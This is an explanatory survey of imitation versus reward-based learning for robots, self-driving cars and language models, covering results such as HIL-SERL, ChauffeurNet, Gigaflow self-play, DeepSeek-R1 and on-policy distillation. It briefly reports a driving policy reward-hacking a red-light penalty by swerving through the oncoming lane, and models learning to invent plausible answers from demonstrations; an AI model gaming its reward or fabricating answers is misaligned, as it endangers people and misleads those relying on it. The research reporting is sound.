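HIL-SERL trains a small, separate policy for each task. Amin and colleagues start from a vision-language-action model already fine-tuned on demonstrations and improve it through practice. After each attempt, a person records whether it succeeded. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure. Actions that improve this prediction by more than a set threshold are labeled "Advantage: positive" in the training data, and the rest are labeled "Advantage: negative". The model trains on all the data, with the label as part of its input. In use, it always receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that went with faster progress.

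Four robots practiced folding T-shirts and shorts, making 300 attempts in each of two rounds without human corrections. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and the number of items folded per hour rose by 50% overall. Robots also practiced assembling boxes, with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds. This doubled the number of boxes assembled per hour, although output fell after the first round. If no attempt ran past the task's time limit, the practice took at most about 33 robot-hours for the clothes and 320 for the boxes. Practice also more than doubled hourly output for making espresso and for folding a wider range of clothes, and roughly halved the failure rate on both.

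Amin and colleagues then tested whether practice could remove a specific fault. Their fine-tuned policy often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. Two standard reinforcement learning methods given the same data for T-shirts and shorts produced far fewer folded items per hour than their method did, so the learning method also mattered. However, the main experiments do not compare practice with spending the same number of hours on more demonstrations.

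### Q-Planning: practice without takeovers

In *Beyond Imitation*, Giridhar, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) use Q-Planning, which leaves the cloned policy unchanged and trains a separate network to estimate the long-run reward of a block of actions. At each decision, the cloned policy proposes several dozen blocks, the network scores them, and the robot carries out their average, weighted toward the higher-scoring blocks. Failed attempts are poor examples to clone, but the network can learn from them which blocks to avoid.

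The team cloned a policy from 100 demonstrations of each of two tasks for a pair of robot arms, then ran five rounds of 20 attempts. Success rose from 40% to 90% at stacking cups and from 25% to 80% at slotting a card into a wallet. People reset the scene and recorded whether each attempt succeeded, but never took control. Cloning only the successful attempts reached 55% and 30%, which supports the claim that failures contain useful information.

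The size of the improvement is uncertain because each rate comes from the 20 practice attempts in one round. The scores' contribution to it is also unclear. With the published settings, the best block can get at most 2.7 times the weight of the worst, so the robot's movement is fairly close to a plain average of the proposals. A test with a plain average would show how much the scoring network adds. The method also can't discover a movement that the cloned policy would almost never propose.

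| | HIL-SERL | π\*0.6 | Q-Planning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting policy | Untrained, with 20–30 demonstrations in store | Large model fine-tuned on the task | Policy cloned from 100 demonstrations |
| Practice per task | 1 to 6 hours | 600 attempts for T-shirts and shorts, 1,920 for boxes | 100 attempts |
| Human help during practice | Resets and corrections | Resets and success labels, plus corrections for boxes | Resets and success labels |
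| Success | 100%, against 49.7% for imitation | Above 90%, except on the wider range of clothes | 40% to 90% and 25% to 80% |
| Speed | 5.4 seconds, against 9.6 for imitation | 50% more clothes and twice as many boxes per hour | Not reported |

These results are strong evidence that practice with reward can improve a robot that has demonstrations to learn from, but much weaker evidence about how well the methods would work on a new task. Each team chose its own tasks, tested its own system and set up the competing methods, so it had many chances to favour its own design unintentionally. Tests by other groups can have the opposite bias. *ReF-HIL* (2026), for example, ran the public HIL-SERL code on five other tasks, but as a competitor to the paper's own method. A trial in which an independent group chose the tasks and ran every system would be more informative than another success rate reported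 by a system's own developers.

### Walking, and why manipulation is harder

Robots can learn to walk without demonstrations, mainly in simulation. In 2019, Hwangbo and colleagues trained policies for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, entirely in a simulator and then ran them on the real robot. To make the simulator realistic enough, they measured how the robot's motors responded to commands and trained a network to reproduce those responses. Two years later, Rudin and colleagues simulated thousands of robots at once and took under four minutes to train a policy to walk on flat ground.

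Imitation can also be useful after reinforcement learning. In 2020, Lee and colleagues first used reinforcement learning to train a walking policy in simulation, where they gave it the exact shape of the ground and the friction under the robot's feet. They then trained a second policy to copy the first using only the measurements available on the real robot. Because the first policy had learned by trial and error, no person or animal had to show the robot how to walk.

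Walking suits this approach because the simulator mostly has to model one known body and the ground. Rewards are also frequent, since even a poor policy moves forward a little and can learn to move further. These advantages sometimes make simulation unnecessary. In 2022, Wu and colleagues trained a real four-legged robot from scratch to roll off its back, stand up and walk in about an hour.

In manipulation, the simulator also has to model every object the robot touches, including how it slips, bends or jams. Zeng and colleagues used two simulators for pushing a T-shaped block, and warn that the choice of simulator can substantially affect the results even for this task. Cloth, cables and liquids are even harder to simulate. Reward is also usually rare, because a robot moving at random will almost never insert a memory card or fold a shirt.

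Simulation has nevertheless worked for some manipulation tasks. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, using about 13,000 years of simulated experience. A planning program can also replace human demonstrations on the real robot. Le Fil Robotique's *De la préformation à la maîtrise* (2026), an AI-written news summary, describes a hand that learned to rotate an object from 20 runs by a planner, recorded in 12 minutes. It practiced for 7 more minutes, dropping the object about three times, and then succeeded in all five test attempts. After 20 minutes, it turned the object more than five times as fast as the planner had.

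## Evidence from driving

The robot hand dropped an object about three times while learning to rotate it, without harming anyone, but trial and error with a car on a public road would be dangerous. Demonstrations are plentiful, because any car with the right sensors can record its driver, but the recordings contain very few crashes or near misses. Nearly all comparisons between imitation and learning from reward therefore come from simulators.

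### Causal confusion

An imitator can drive worse when it receives more information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two cloned driving policies. One receives a picture of the road and the dashboard, and the other the same picture with the dashboard covered. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both policies predict the driver's braking well. On the road, the policy with the covered dashboard brakes for pedestrians, while the other brakes only if the light is already on. Because that policy now controls the brake, the light stays off and the car doesn't stop.

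Suppose a program records ten pictures a second, and the driver brakes once a minute for three seconds. An indicator light in each picture shows whether the driver was braking in the previous one. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong twice a minute, on the first picture of the braking and the first picture after it. It agrees with the driver on 598 pictures out of 600, but a car that follows it will never start to brake. The rule would look just as accurate on further recordings.

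De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in two control tasks and three Atari games by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the input. In the games, this action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. With the same networks and demonstrations, the policies that received this extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those without it, or failed completely. In Pong, the policy with the extra number predicted held-out actions better but played worse.

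They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one that did not, but drove only about half as far and had about twice as many collisions.

### Repeating the last action

A car's recent path reveals what the driver just did, and drivers usually keep doing the same thing. A policy can therefore predict most actions by repeating the previous one. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. In a related failure, a policy that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped, so it may never set off again after a red light. Cowling's robot arms failed similarly when they learned to wait from the operator's opening pauses.

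De Haan and colleagues address this problem by training one network that can act on any subset of its inputs. During training, a random mask hides some of the inputs, and the network also receives the mask. The program then searches for the mask that leaves only the inputs that caused the demonstrator's actions. With 30 inputs there are about a billion masks, so the program tries a few and estimates from the results how much each input helps or hurts. It can score a mask by the total reward the policy earns with that mask, or it can query the demonstrator about what to do in states where different masks lead to different actions.

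On the two control tasks, a few tens of trial runs removed most of the damage. Demonstrator queries also helped there, and the method needed far fewer of them than DAgger. Trial runs also improved performance on all three Atari games, where demonstrator queries were ineffective. But trial runs are much less attractive for a real car, because testing a mask that leaves only the brake light visible means driving a car that won't brake.

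The copycat paper's method avoids trial runs by training the network to discard information about the previous action, except what it needs to predict the next one. However, *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that each form of the problem has needed its own fix, and that nobody has shown that these fixes carry over to other forms. DAgger is more general but requires an available demonstrator. Some researchers reject the causal explanation and attribute the problem to distribution shift alone.

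Memory can help, as it did for the robot that tipped a pill out of a bottle, so hiding all past information from the agent is not a good general solution.

### ChauffeurNet

Waymo, which develops driverless taxis, ran into both distribution shift and causal confusion in an early attempt to clone human driving. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) used recordings equivalent to about 60 days of continuous driving. ALVINN had learned to follow a road from about five minutes of driving, but ChauffeurNet also had to handle traffic, signs and junctions.

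To make the task easier, a separate perception system converted the sensor data into a view from above. This view showed the map, the traffic lights, the intended route, the car's past positions and a box for every other road user. The network predicted the car's path for the next two seconds, and a controller steered the car along it.

The car's past positions gave the network a shortcut, like the brake light. The network could learn to stop at a stop sign only when the car was already slowing down. Bansal and colleagues therefore hid the past positions in half of the training examples. They tested the finished network in 20 simulated scenes, with and without the stop sign, and it behaved correctly in all of them.

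Even with this fix, the cloned policy got stuck behind parked cars or hit them. The team made three further changes:

- *Disturbed paths.* A program shifted the middle of a recorded path by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original. This resembles ALVINN's shifted pictures.
- *Losses for bad outcomes.* Training penalised predicted paths that hit something or left the road.
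- *Imitation dropout.* For a random half of the examples, training dropped the losses for matching the driver's position, heading and speed at each moment. The remaining losses still penalised straying from the line the driver had followed.

The collision loss measures the overlap between the car and other road users at each predicted moment:

L_collision = (1/n) · Σ B(x, y) · O(x, y)

The sum covers all n pixels of the view from above. B is the predicted probability that the car covers a pixel, and O is 1 if another road user covers it and 0 otherwise. The recordings contained no collisions, so on their own they would have made this loss have little effect once the network predicted the driver's path fairly well. Some of the disturbed paths ran into other vehicles, so the loss continued to correct the network throughout training.

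All versions of the network could follow lanes and stop at signs and red lights in simulation. The team then ran 20 variations of each of three harder situations. When the car started off-centre before a bend, the cloned policy never recovered. Training it on disturbed paths as well let it recover in the half of the runs with lower starting speeds, and the final version recovered in every run. The final version hit a parked car in only 10% of runs, compared with about half for every other version. Behind a slow car, however, it twice tried to pass and grazed the edge of the road. A version that simply gave imitation less weight did better there.

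The cloned policy predicted held-out human driving more accurately than the final version but drove much worse. The robot experiments also showed that held-out error can be a poor guide to performance.

Bansal and colleagues also ran the final network on a real car, where it handled stop signs and turns. They report no distance or failure rate for these drives, so the road test shows that the network could drive a car but not how safely it drove. They acknowledge that the network was not yet fully competitive with conventional planning software.

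### Adding reward to recorded driving

ChauffeurNet's extra losses judge a predicted path, but during training the car never follows that path and deals with the consequences. Four years later, another Waymo team let the policy practise in a simulator. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of driving from San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. Their policy maximises

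E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ] + λ · E[ log π(a | s) ]

The first average is over the policy's own simulated driving, and the second is over the recordings. The reward is 0 if the car stays at least a metre from other road users and from the edge of the road, and falls below 0 as the car gets closer. The reward doesn't cover making progress or obeying traffic law, so the policy has to learn both from the human drivers.

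To find difficult segments, the team trained a classifier to predict whether one of Waymo's planners would have a collision or a near miss in a given segment. The team then trained all four policies in the table on the most difficult tenth of the segments. The table shows how often each policy collided or left the road during a test segment. "Closed-loop imitation" is a form of adversarial imitation in which the policy practises in the simulator. The last column compares the distance each policy travelled along the route with the human driver's, over all segments.

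| Training | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All segments | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloning | 5.8% | 3.5% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.2% | 2.6% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.3% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Cloning and reward | 2.6% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest 1% of segments, the combined policy failed 38% less often than closed-loop imitation and 40% less often than reward alone. Only its advantage over closed-loop imitation shrank on easier segments. Over all segments, closed-loop imitation failed slightly less often than the combined policy, but the difference is about as large as the variation between training runs. These results support the view that human recordings are enough for common situations and that reward is most useful in rare ones.

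The choice of recordings also made a large difference. When evaluated on the hardest 1% of segments, a policy cloned on all the segments had a failure rate of 9.7%, compared with 5.8% for one cloned on only the hardest 10%. Restricting the training data further, to the hardest 1%, raised the rate to 7.7%, so a policy trained by imitation alone still needs plenty of data.

The combined policy's safety is harder to judge because it covered only 88% of the human driver's distance, and a car that travels less far has fewer chances to hit something. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without a major loss of safety.

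The other feature has the opposite effect. Surrounding vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not react, so a car that slowed unexpectedly might be hit from behind. These rear-end collisions made up 15 of 40 sampled failures by the combined policy, compared with 6 of 40 for closed-loop imitation.

### Driving without human recordings

Training on reward alone did badly in Waymo's test, but a much larger experiment at Apple succeeded without any human driving data. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, built a simulator called Gigaflow in which up to 150 road users share each small world. One network controls all of them and learns from all their experience. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one eight-GPU machine. The team estimates a cost of less than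 $5 per million kilometres, or less than $8,000 for the full run.

Without further training, the policy beat the best earlier specialised systems on three driving benchmarks. One of the benchmarks, Waymax, starts from scenes that Waymo's cars recorded. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 of these scenes, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. In many of the others, the car was already touching something when the scene began.

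In a longer test, the simulated vehicles averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but the two figures are not comparable because every simulated vehicle used the same policy, with settings that put safety first. On a real road, the policy would have to deal with human drivers and faulty sensor readings.

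### What the simulator and reward supplied

Although Gigaflow used no recordings of people, its designers supplied a lot of knowledge about driving. The reward has nine terms, which cover reaching the destination, collisions, leaving the road, comfort, lane position, speed, reversing, red lights and time. Some, such as the term for staying near the centre of the lane, are the kind of hint about how to drive that Knox and colleagues criticised.

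The designers also varied the weights on these terms between drivers, so that the policy would encounter both cautious and reckless traffic. Some vehicles occasionally failed to see others, and some braked for no reason. Simulated red lights lasted at most ten seconds because an agent that values early rewards more than later ones might learn to run a longer light.

The policy also receives the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, with some added noise, along with a map and the remaining distance to its goal. *Pictura* (2026) points out that hardly any on-board sensors can supply such information. When a policy learns from images instead, each step of experience takes far more computation. Reinforcement learning would need too many of these steps, so *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains its image-based policy with a form of DAgger, in traffic made up of copies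 of the same policy. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say they can't claim their policy works in the physical world until someone transfers it there.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) of the University of Tartu in Estonia tried to reproduce the approach on a map of Tartu. They report a score of about 30 out of 100 on one standard set of simulated routes, compared with 93 for Apple's policy. Their networks were about a tenth of the size of Apple's and trained on at most 630 years of driving, so the gap is weak evidence against the approach.

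The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalized the car for crossing it. In about 16% of the red-light violations the team examined, the car drove around the end of the line through the oncoming lane, a clear case of reward hacking.

The cars also developed their own rules for giving way. In 63 tests, one car approached a junction on the main road and another approached from a side road with a give-way line. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59% of the tests. When the team hid the line from the policy, the outcome changed in only one test. Two copies of the policy can avoid each other this way, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

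### Adding a little human driving

Agents can learn such conventions from human recordings without a separate reward for each one. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) replaced Apple's nine terms with a reward of 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They cloned a policy from 30 minutes of human driving and used a KL penalty to keep the self-play policy close to it. Self-play supplied 63 years of simulated experience. The table shows results in replayed human traffic, with a leading imitation method for comparison.

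| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play only | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play and cloned policy | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

With only 30 minutes of recordings, self-play worked far better than imitation. Adding human driving to self-play had a less certain benefit, because at-fault collisions fell by two-thirds but the car left the road more often. The method also uses human data beyond those 30 minutes, because the simulator takes its starting positions and destinations from Waymo's recordings.

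### Vehicles on public roads

Companies that test or operate automated cars on public roads also describe combining imitation with reward. In December 2025, Waymo wrote that its driving software learns from recorded driving and from practice in simulation, where it receives rewards and penalties. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, a 2025 driving model that writes out its reasoning before choosing a path, learns first from recorded driving and then through reinforcement learning. NVIDIA has run it on a real car in city traffic. Neither account compares crash rates on the road with and without reinforcement learning, so the evidence for what each method adds still comes from simulation.

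Sisask and colleagues at Tartu also intend to put their policy in a real car, but consider the present collision rate too high. They plan to train larger networks for longer and to add rewards for specific traffic rules, such as a penalty for driving past pedestrians who are waiting to cross. Other rules are hard to express as a reward. For example, they have not found a general way for a program to decide whether a car gave way properly at a junction, so they suggest learning that from human drivers.

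## Evidence from training language models

A language model can practise far more easily than a robot or a car. Its attempts at a mathematics problem are only text, and a program can check the final answer. Researchers can therefore train the same model on the same questions by imitation and by reward, and compare the results.

### Fine-tuning as behavioural cloning

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. The state is the text so far, including the user's question. The action is the next token, and adding it to the text gives the new state. One answer is a trajectory, and its horizon is the number of tokens, which can be in the thousands when a model writes out its reasoning.

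Engineers first pretrain the model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. They then usually fine-tune it on questions paired with good answers. For a question x and an answer y₁, …, y_T, training minimises

L(θ) = −[ log π_θ(y₁ | x) + log π_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π_θ(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁) ]

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of language models is behavioural cloning with a log loss. It leaves the model exposed to distribution shift, because after an arithmetic mistake the model has to continue from a line that the demonstrator would not have written.

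With InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI set a pattern of training a language model first on demonstrations and then with a reward. People wrote answers for the model to copy, and then ranked several of the model's own answers. OpenAI trained a second network to predict the rankings and used its output as the reward for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes this order as widely adopted, and tests whether a model can learn to reason without first training on demonstrations.

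### Reasoning with and without demonstrations

DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with rewards alone. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program rewarded correct results and use of the required layout. Each answer's advantage was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all have the right layout, every token in a correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and every token in a wrong one gets about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing about how to answer the question correctly.

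R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during 10,400 updates. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

To fix this, DeepSeek trained a second model, R1, in four stages. It first trained the model on thousands of demonstrations of readable reasoning, then used reinforcement learning. In the third stage, it fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, including about 600,000 reasoning answers sampled from the model trained in the second stage. It then used more reinforcement learning, adding rewards for being helpful and harmless. The table gives scores in per cent. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad for school students.

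| Model | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | Coding | Following instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Zero, reward only | 77.9 | 88.1 | 50.0 | 46.6 |
| R1 after the first demonstrations | 59.0 | 58.0 | 57.5 | 71.7 |
| R1 after the first reward stage | 74.0 | 73.9 | 63.5 | 72.0 |
| R1 after 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 64.6 | 78.1 |
| R1, finished | 79.8 | 78.8 | 65.9 | 83.3 |

The small set of demonstrations made the model much better at following instructions, but training on reward improved its mathematics more than the demonstrations did. R1-Zero beat the finished R1 on the Chinese mathematics olympiad. DeepSeek suggests that human answers can limit a model because they often leave out steps such as checking and reconsidering. The table is only weak evidence for that, since R1 was also rewarded for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered its performance.

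R1-Zero started from a pretrained base model rather than a random policy. The base model had learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and books, including much mathematics and code. This pretraining is itself imitation, and it gave the model a 15.6% success rate to start from, so a typical group of 16 answers already contained two or three correct ones. A random policy choosing among 100,000 tokens would produce a particular five-token answer once in 10²⁵ attempts.

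Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. To rule out copied reasoning, DeepSeek repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a model released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After training by reward, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard version fine-tuned to follow instructions. Reward can therefore improve reasoning without another reasoning model to copy, but the base model's training data still included plenty of mathematics written by people.

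### Copying a stronger model

DeepSeek then used R1 as a demonstrator, fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on the 800,000 examples. It also trained a model of the same size by reward alone for more than 10,000 updates.

| Training of the 32-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | Science questions | Coding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward only | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Copying R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

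Imitation clearly outperformed reinforcement learning on the smaller model, and DeepSeek calls it the more economical method. However, the comparison leaves out the cost of training R1, the larger model that the student imitated, whose ability came from reinforcement learning. The student also scored below R1's 79.8% on AIME.

### On-policy distillation

These students trained only on text from their teacher, so they never practised recovering from their own mistakes. On-policy distillation corrects the student on its own text. In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* set out the procedure:

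1. The student writes an answer.
2. The teacher model reads it and calculates the probability that it would have given to each token, given the text before it.
3. Each token's score is log π_teacher − log π_student.
4. An update makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.
5. The updated student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5, the score is about 0.6 when the teacher would have given it 0.9, and −3.9 when the teacher would have given it 0.01. The average score over the student's choices is the negative KL divergence between the two models, so it reaches its maximum of zero when they agree.

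Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the correct answer is zero because the ice melts, but the student treated it as plain arithmetic. The student's worst scores fell on the tokens that began the wrong line of thought, whereas a reward for the final answer would have penalised every token equally. The wrong answer itself received almost no penalty because it followed naturally from what came before. As with the car at the cliff, agreeing with the demonstrator is easy once the mistake has happened. The lab also tried crediting each token with later scores as well as its own, and found no improvement.

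The method was inspired by DAgger, which also asks the demonstrator about states that the learner reaches. In DAgger the demonstrator supplies the right action, but here the teacher only scores the action that the student took. A student that never writes the right token can't learn it this way, so engineers usually fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers first. Queries take much less work than they did for the kart, because the teacher can score a whole answer in a single pass without writing anything.

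The Qwen3 Technical Report compares reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, starting from a student model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800.

Thinking Machines Lab ran its own version with an 8-billion-parameter student. Ordinary fine-tuning on 400,000 prompts brought the student to 60%, and 150 updates of on-policy distillation raised that to 70%. The lab estimated that fine-tuning alone would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. By that estimate, on-policy distillation would use about 9 times less compute if the teacher's answers already exist and 30 times less if the teacher has to generate them. Both ratios assume that the fine-tuning trend continues, because nobody ran the larger fine-tuning job.

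In another test, the lab trained a model with reinforcement learning for 70 updates and then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 updates. The lab estimates that this took 50 to 100 times less compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher.

By 2026 on-policy distillation was common. Fu, Huang and colleagues list the developers of Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among those who have reported using it. Their own paper is about its failures, and a summary of it, *On Policy Distillation* (2026), reports that scoring one token at a time is brittle on long tasks. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues at Apple write in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* that it is still unclear when the teacher's scores help or harm, and which teacher to choose. The large savings in 2025 are therefore good evidence that the method works for mathematics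 with a closely related teacher, but weaker evidence for anything else.

### Rewards from a written solution

Sometimes no stronger model is available, but each problem has a written solution. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) turn such solutions into rewards for tasks with many parts. If a model gets each part right 90% of the time, it completes a 20-part task in 12% of attempts but a 100-part task only about once in 38,000. Rewarding only the final answer therefore gives almost no information on the longer task.

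One method uses a language model to extract intermediate results, such as lemmas, from a single reference solution, then rewards each stretch of the student model's text for the new results it reaches. This would be close to plain imitation if every token of the solution counted as a result, and ordinary reinforcement learning if only the final answer did.

Rewards for partial progress can backfire, as they did in the boat race. Here a student might collect lemmas instead of finishing the proof. To prevent this, the method gives a student that reaches the final answer full credit for every intermediate result, even if it took another route. The paper proves that if some policy can reliably solve the problem, the best policies are the same as when only the final answer is rewarded. On very hard mathematics problems, where rewarding only the final answer led to no progress, the partial rewards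 raised the success rate.

### Generalisation to changed rules

A model that copies answers may learn the method behind them or only their surface features. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested this by changing the rules after training. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". Other tests changed the colour of the cards or the city where the model had to navigate.

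All the models started from the same fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 and then received equal compute for either more fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In the table, the scores for new directions count correct steps.

| Change in the test | Before | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New card values, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| New card values, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
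| New directions, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| New directions, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| New card colour, images | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| New cities, images | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

In every row, fine-tuning made the model worse and training with reward made it better. But reward did not replace demonstrations. When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial fine-tuning in the card game, every run failed because the model rambled and the program could not find an answer to score. Reinforcement learning also failed to rescue a model that had been fine-tuned for too long.

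Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the collapse in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. They found that the model had learned to ignore the instructions because they were identical in every training example. They tested this with Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, by telling the model to answer with numbers but scoring it as if the old words "up", "down", "left" and "right" were still correct. The model did about as well as before, so it could still solve the puzzle but was ignoring the new instruction.

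They then replaced the four words with random ones in each training example and stated the new words' meanings in the prompt, which largely fixed the problem. Adding written reasoning to the demonstrations helped with harder puzzles, and the two changes together matched or beat reinforcement learning on their tests. But the reasoning came from a model they had first trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks.

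The amount of data matters too. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that reinforcement learning trains on several answers to each question, eight in their setup, while fine-tuning often uses one. They trained models on mathematics and tested them on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. With one answer per question, fine-tuning did about as well as reinforcement learning on mathematics but worse on the other tasks. Fine-tuning on as many correct answers as reinforcement learning had used, about 39,000, closed most of the gap. Adding 98,000 incorrect answers, to match the full reinforcement learning data, closed the rest. Incorrect answers may help because many of their steps are still right.

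In the one-answer tests, copying answers from a model already trained by reward generalised better than copying those from a stronger but less similar model. With the full amount of data, a mixture of 90% answers from the reward-trained model and 10% from the stronger model beat reinforcement learning.

Some of the original gap may have come from answer formatting rather than reasoning. On one multiple-choice exam with up to ten options, the model trained to imitate the stronger model scored 1.1%, far below what guessing would give, probably because it failed to put its answers in the expected form.

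The title of Chu and colleagues' paper therefore describes narrow, repetitive demonstrations better than imitation in general. But neither reply shows that demonstrations make reward unnecessary, since in both cases the best demonstrations came from models trained by reinforcement learning.

### Forgetting old skills

Training on a new task can also damage a model's existing abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Training with reward hardly changed the old skills, whereas fine-tuning improved performance on the new task but caused substantial losses elsewhere.

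They attribute the difference to how far each method moves the model from the original. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in style X 30% of the time, correctly in style Y 10% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Reinforcement learning strengthens the correct answers the model already gives, which moves it towards 75% X and 25% Y. The KL divergence of this policy from the original is about 0.9, the smallest possible for a policy that is always right. If the demonstrator always uses style Y, fine-tuning moves the model towards 100% Y, with a divergence of 2.3.

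The KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition task and 71% in the language models. Two results suggest that the training data matter more than the use of reward. Fine-tuning the small image-recognition network on labels chosen to change it as little as possible caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. A language model trained only on its own correct answers, with new ones sampled as it learned, forgot about as little as with full reinforcement learning.

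Later work supports the finding about reward more strongly than it supports the formula. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, so KL divergence accounted for about a quarter of the variation. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate correlation on one dataset. On another, the correlation was often negative, meaning that models that had moved further tended to forget less. With only six results per combination of model and task, the negative correlations cast doubt on the formula but don't refute it.

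*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) offers a plausible explanation for the mixed results. It argues that staying close to the old model on the new task protects old skills only if the two tasks involve similar text. The loss on an old task is bounded by how far the new model diverges from the old one on that task's own text, which engineers may no longer have.

If the old training data is available, developers can mix examples from it into the new data. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified model with one old and one new behaviour. Fine-tuning on new examples alone eventually erases the old behaviour. If 20% of the examples are old, the model still shows the old behaviour 20% of the time. Reinforcement learning preserves the old behaviour better in this analysis, but its target explicitly includes that behaviour.

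On-policy distillation offers another remedy, with the model's earlier version as the teacher. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned a model on its internal documents, mixed with ordinary chat:

| Model | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Fine-tuned on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Fine-tuned on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
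| The same, then distilled from the original | 41% | 83% |

The last step restored most of the lost skill and kept the new knowledge. Reinforcement learning alone would have been a poor substitute for the documents, because a model can't be rewarded for facts it never produces. However, a bad choice of teacher can increase forgetting. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) derives this result for teachers whose answers differ from those the original model would give, but the derivation assumes that KL divergence predicts forgetting.

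### Demonstrators who know more than the student

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to make things up. *Learning from imitation*, from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, explains that people draw on background knowledge when they write demonstrations, and a model that copies them may lack it. Suppose people are asked when various schools opened, and they know the year 95% of the time and otherwise write "I don't know". A model that knows none of the years can't tell which questions people could answer, so the policy that best fits the data names a plausible year 95% of the time.

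Conversely, a student that knows every year but can't predict which ones the people didn't know will still claim ignorance in 5% of cases.

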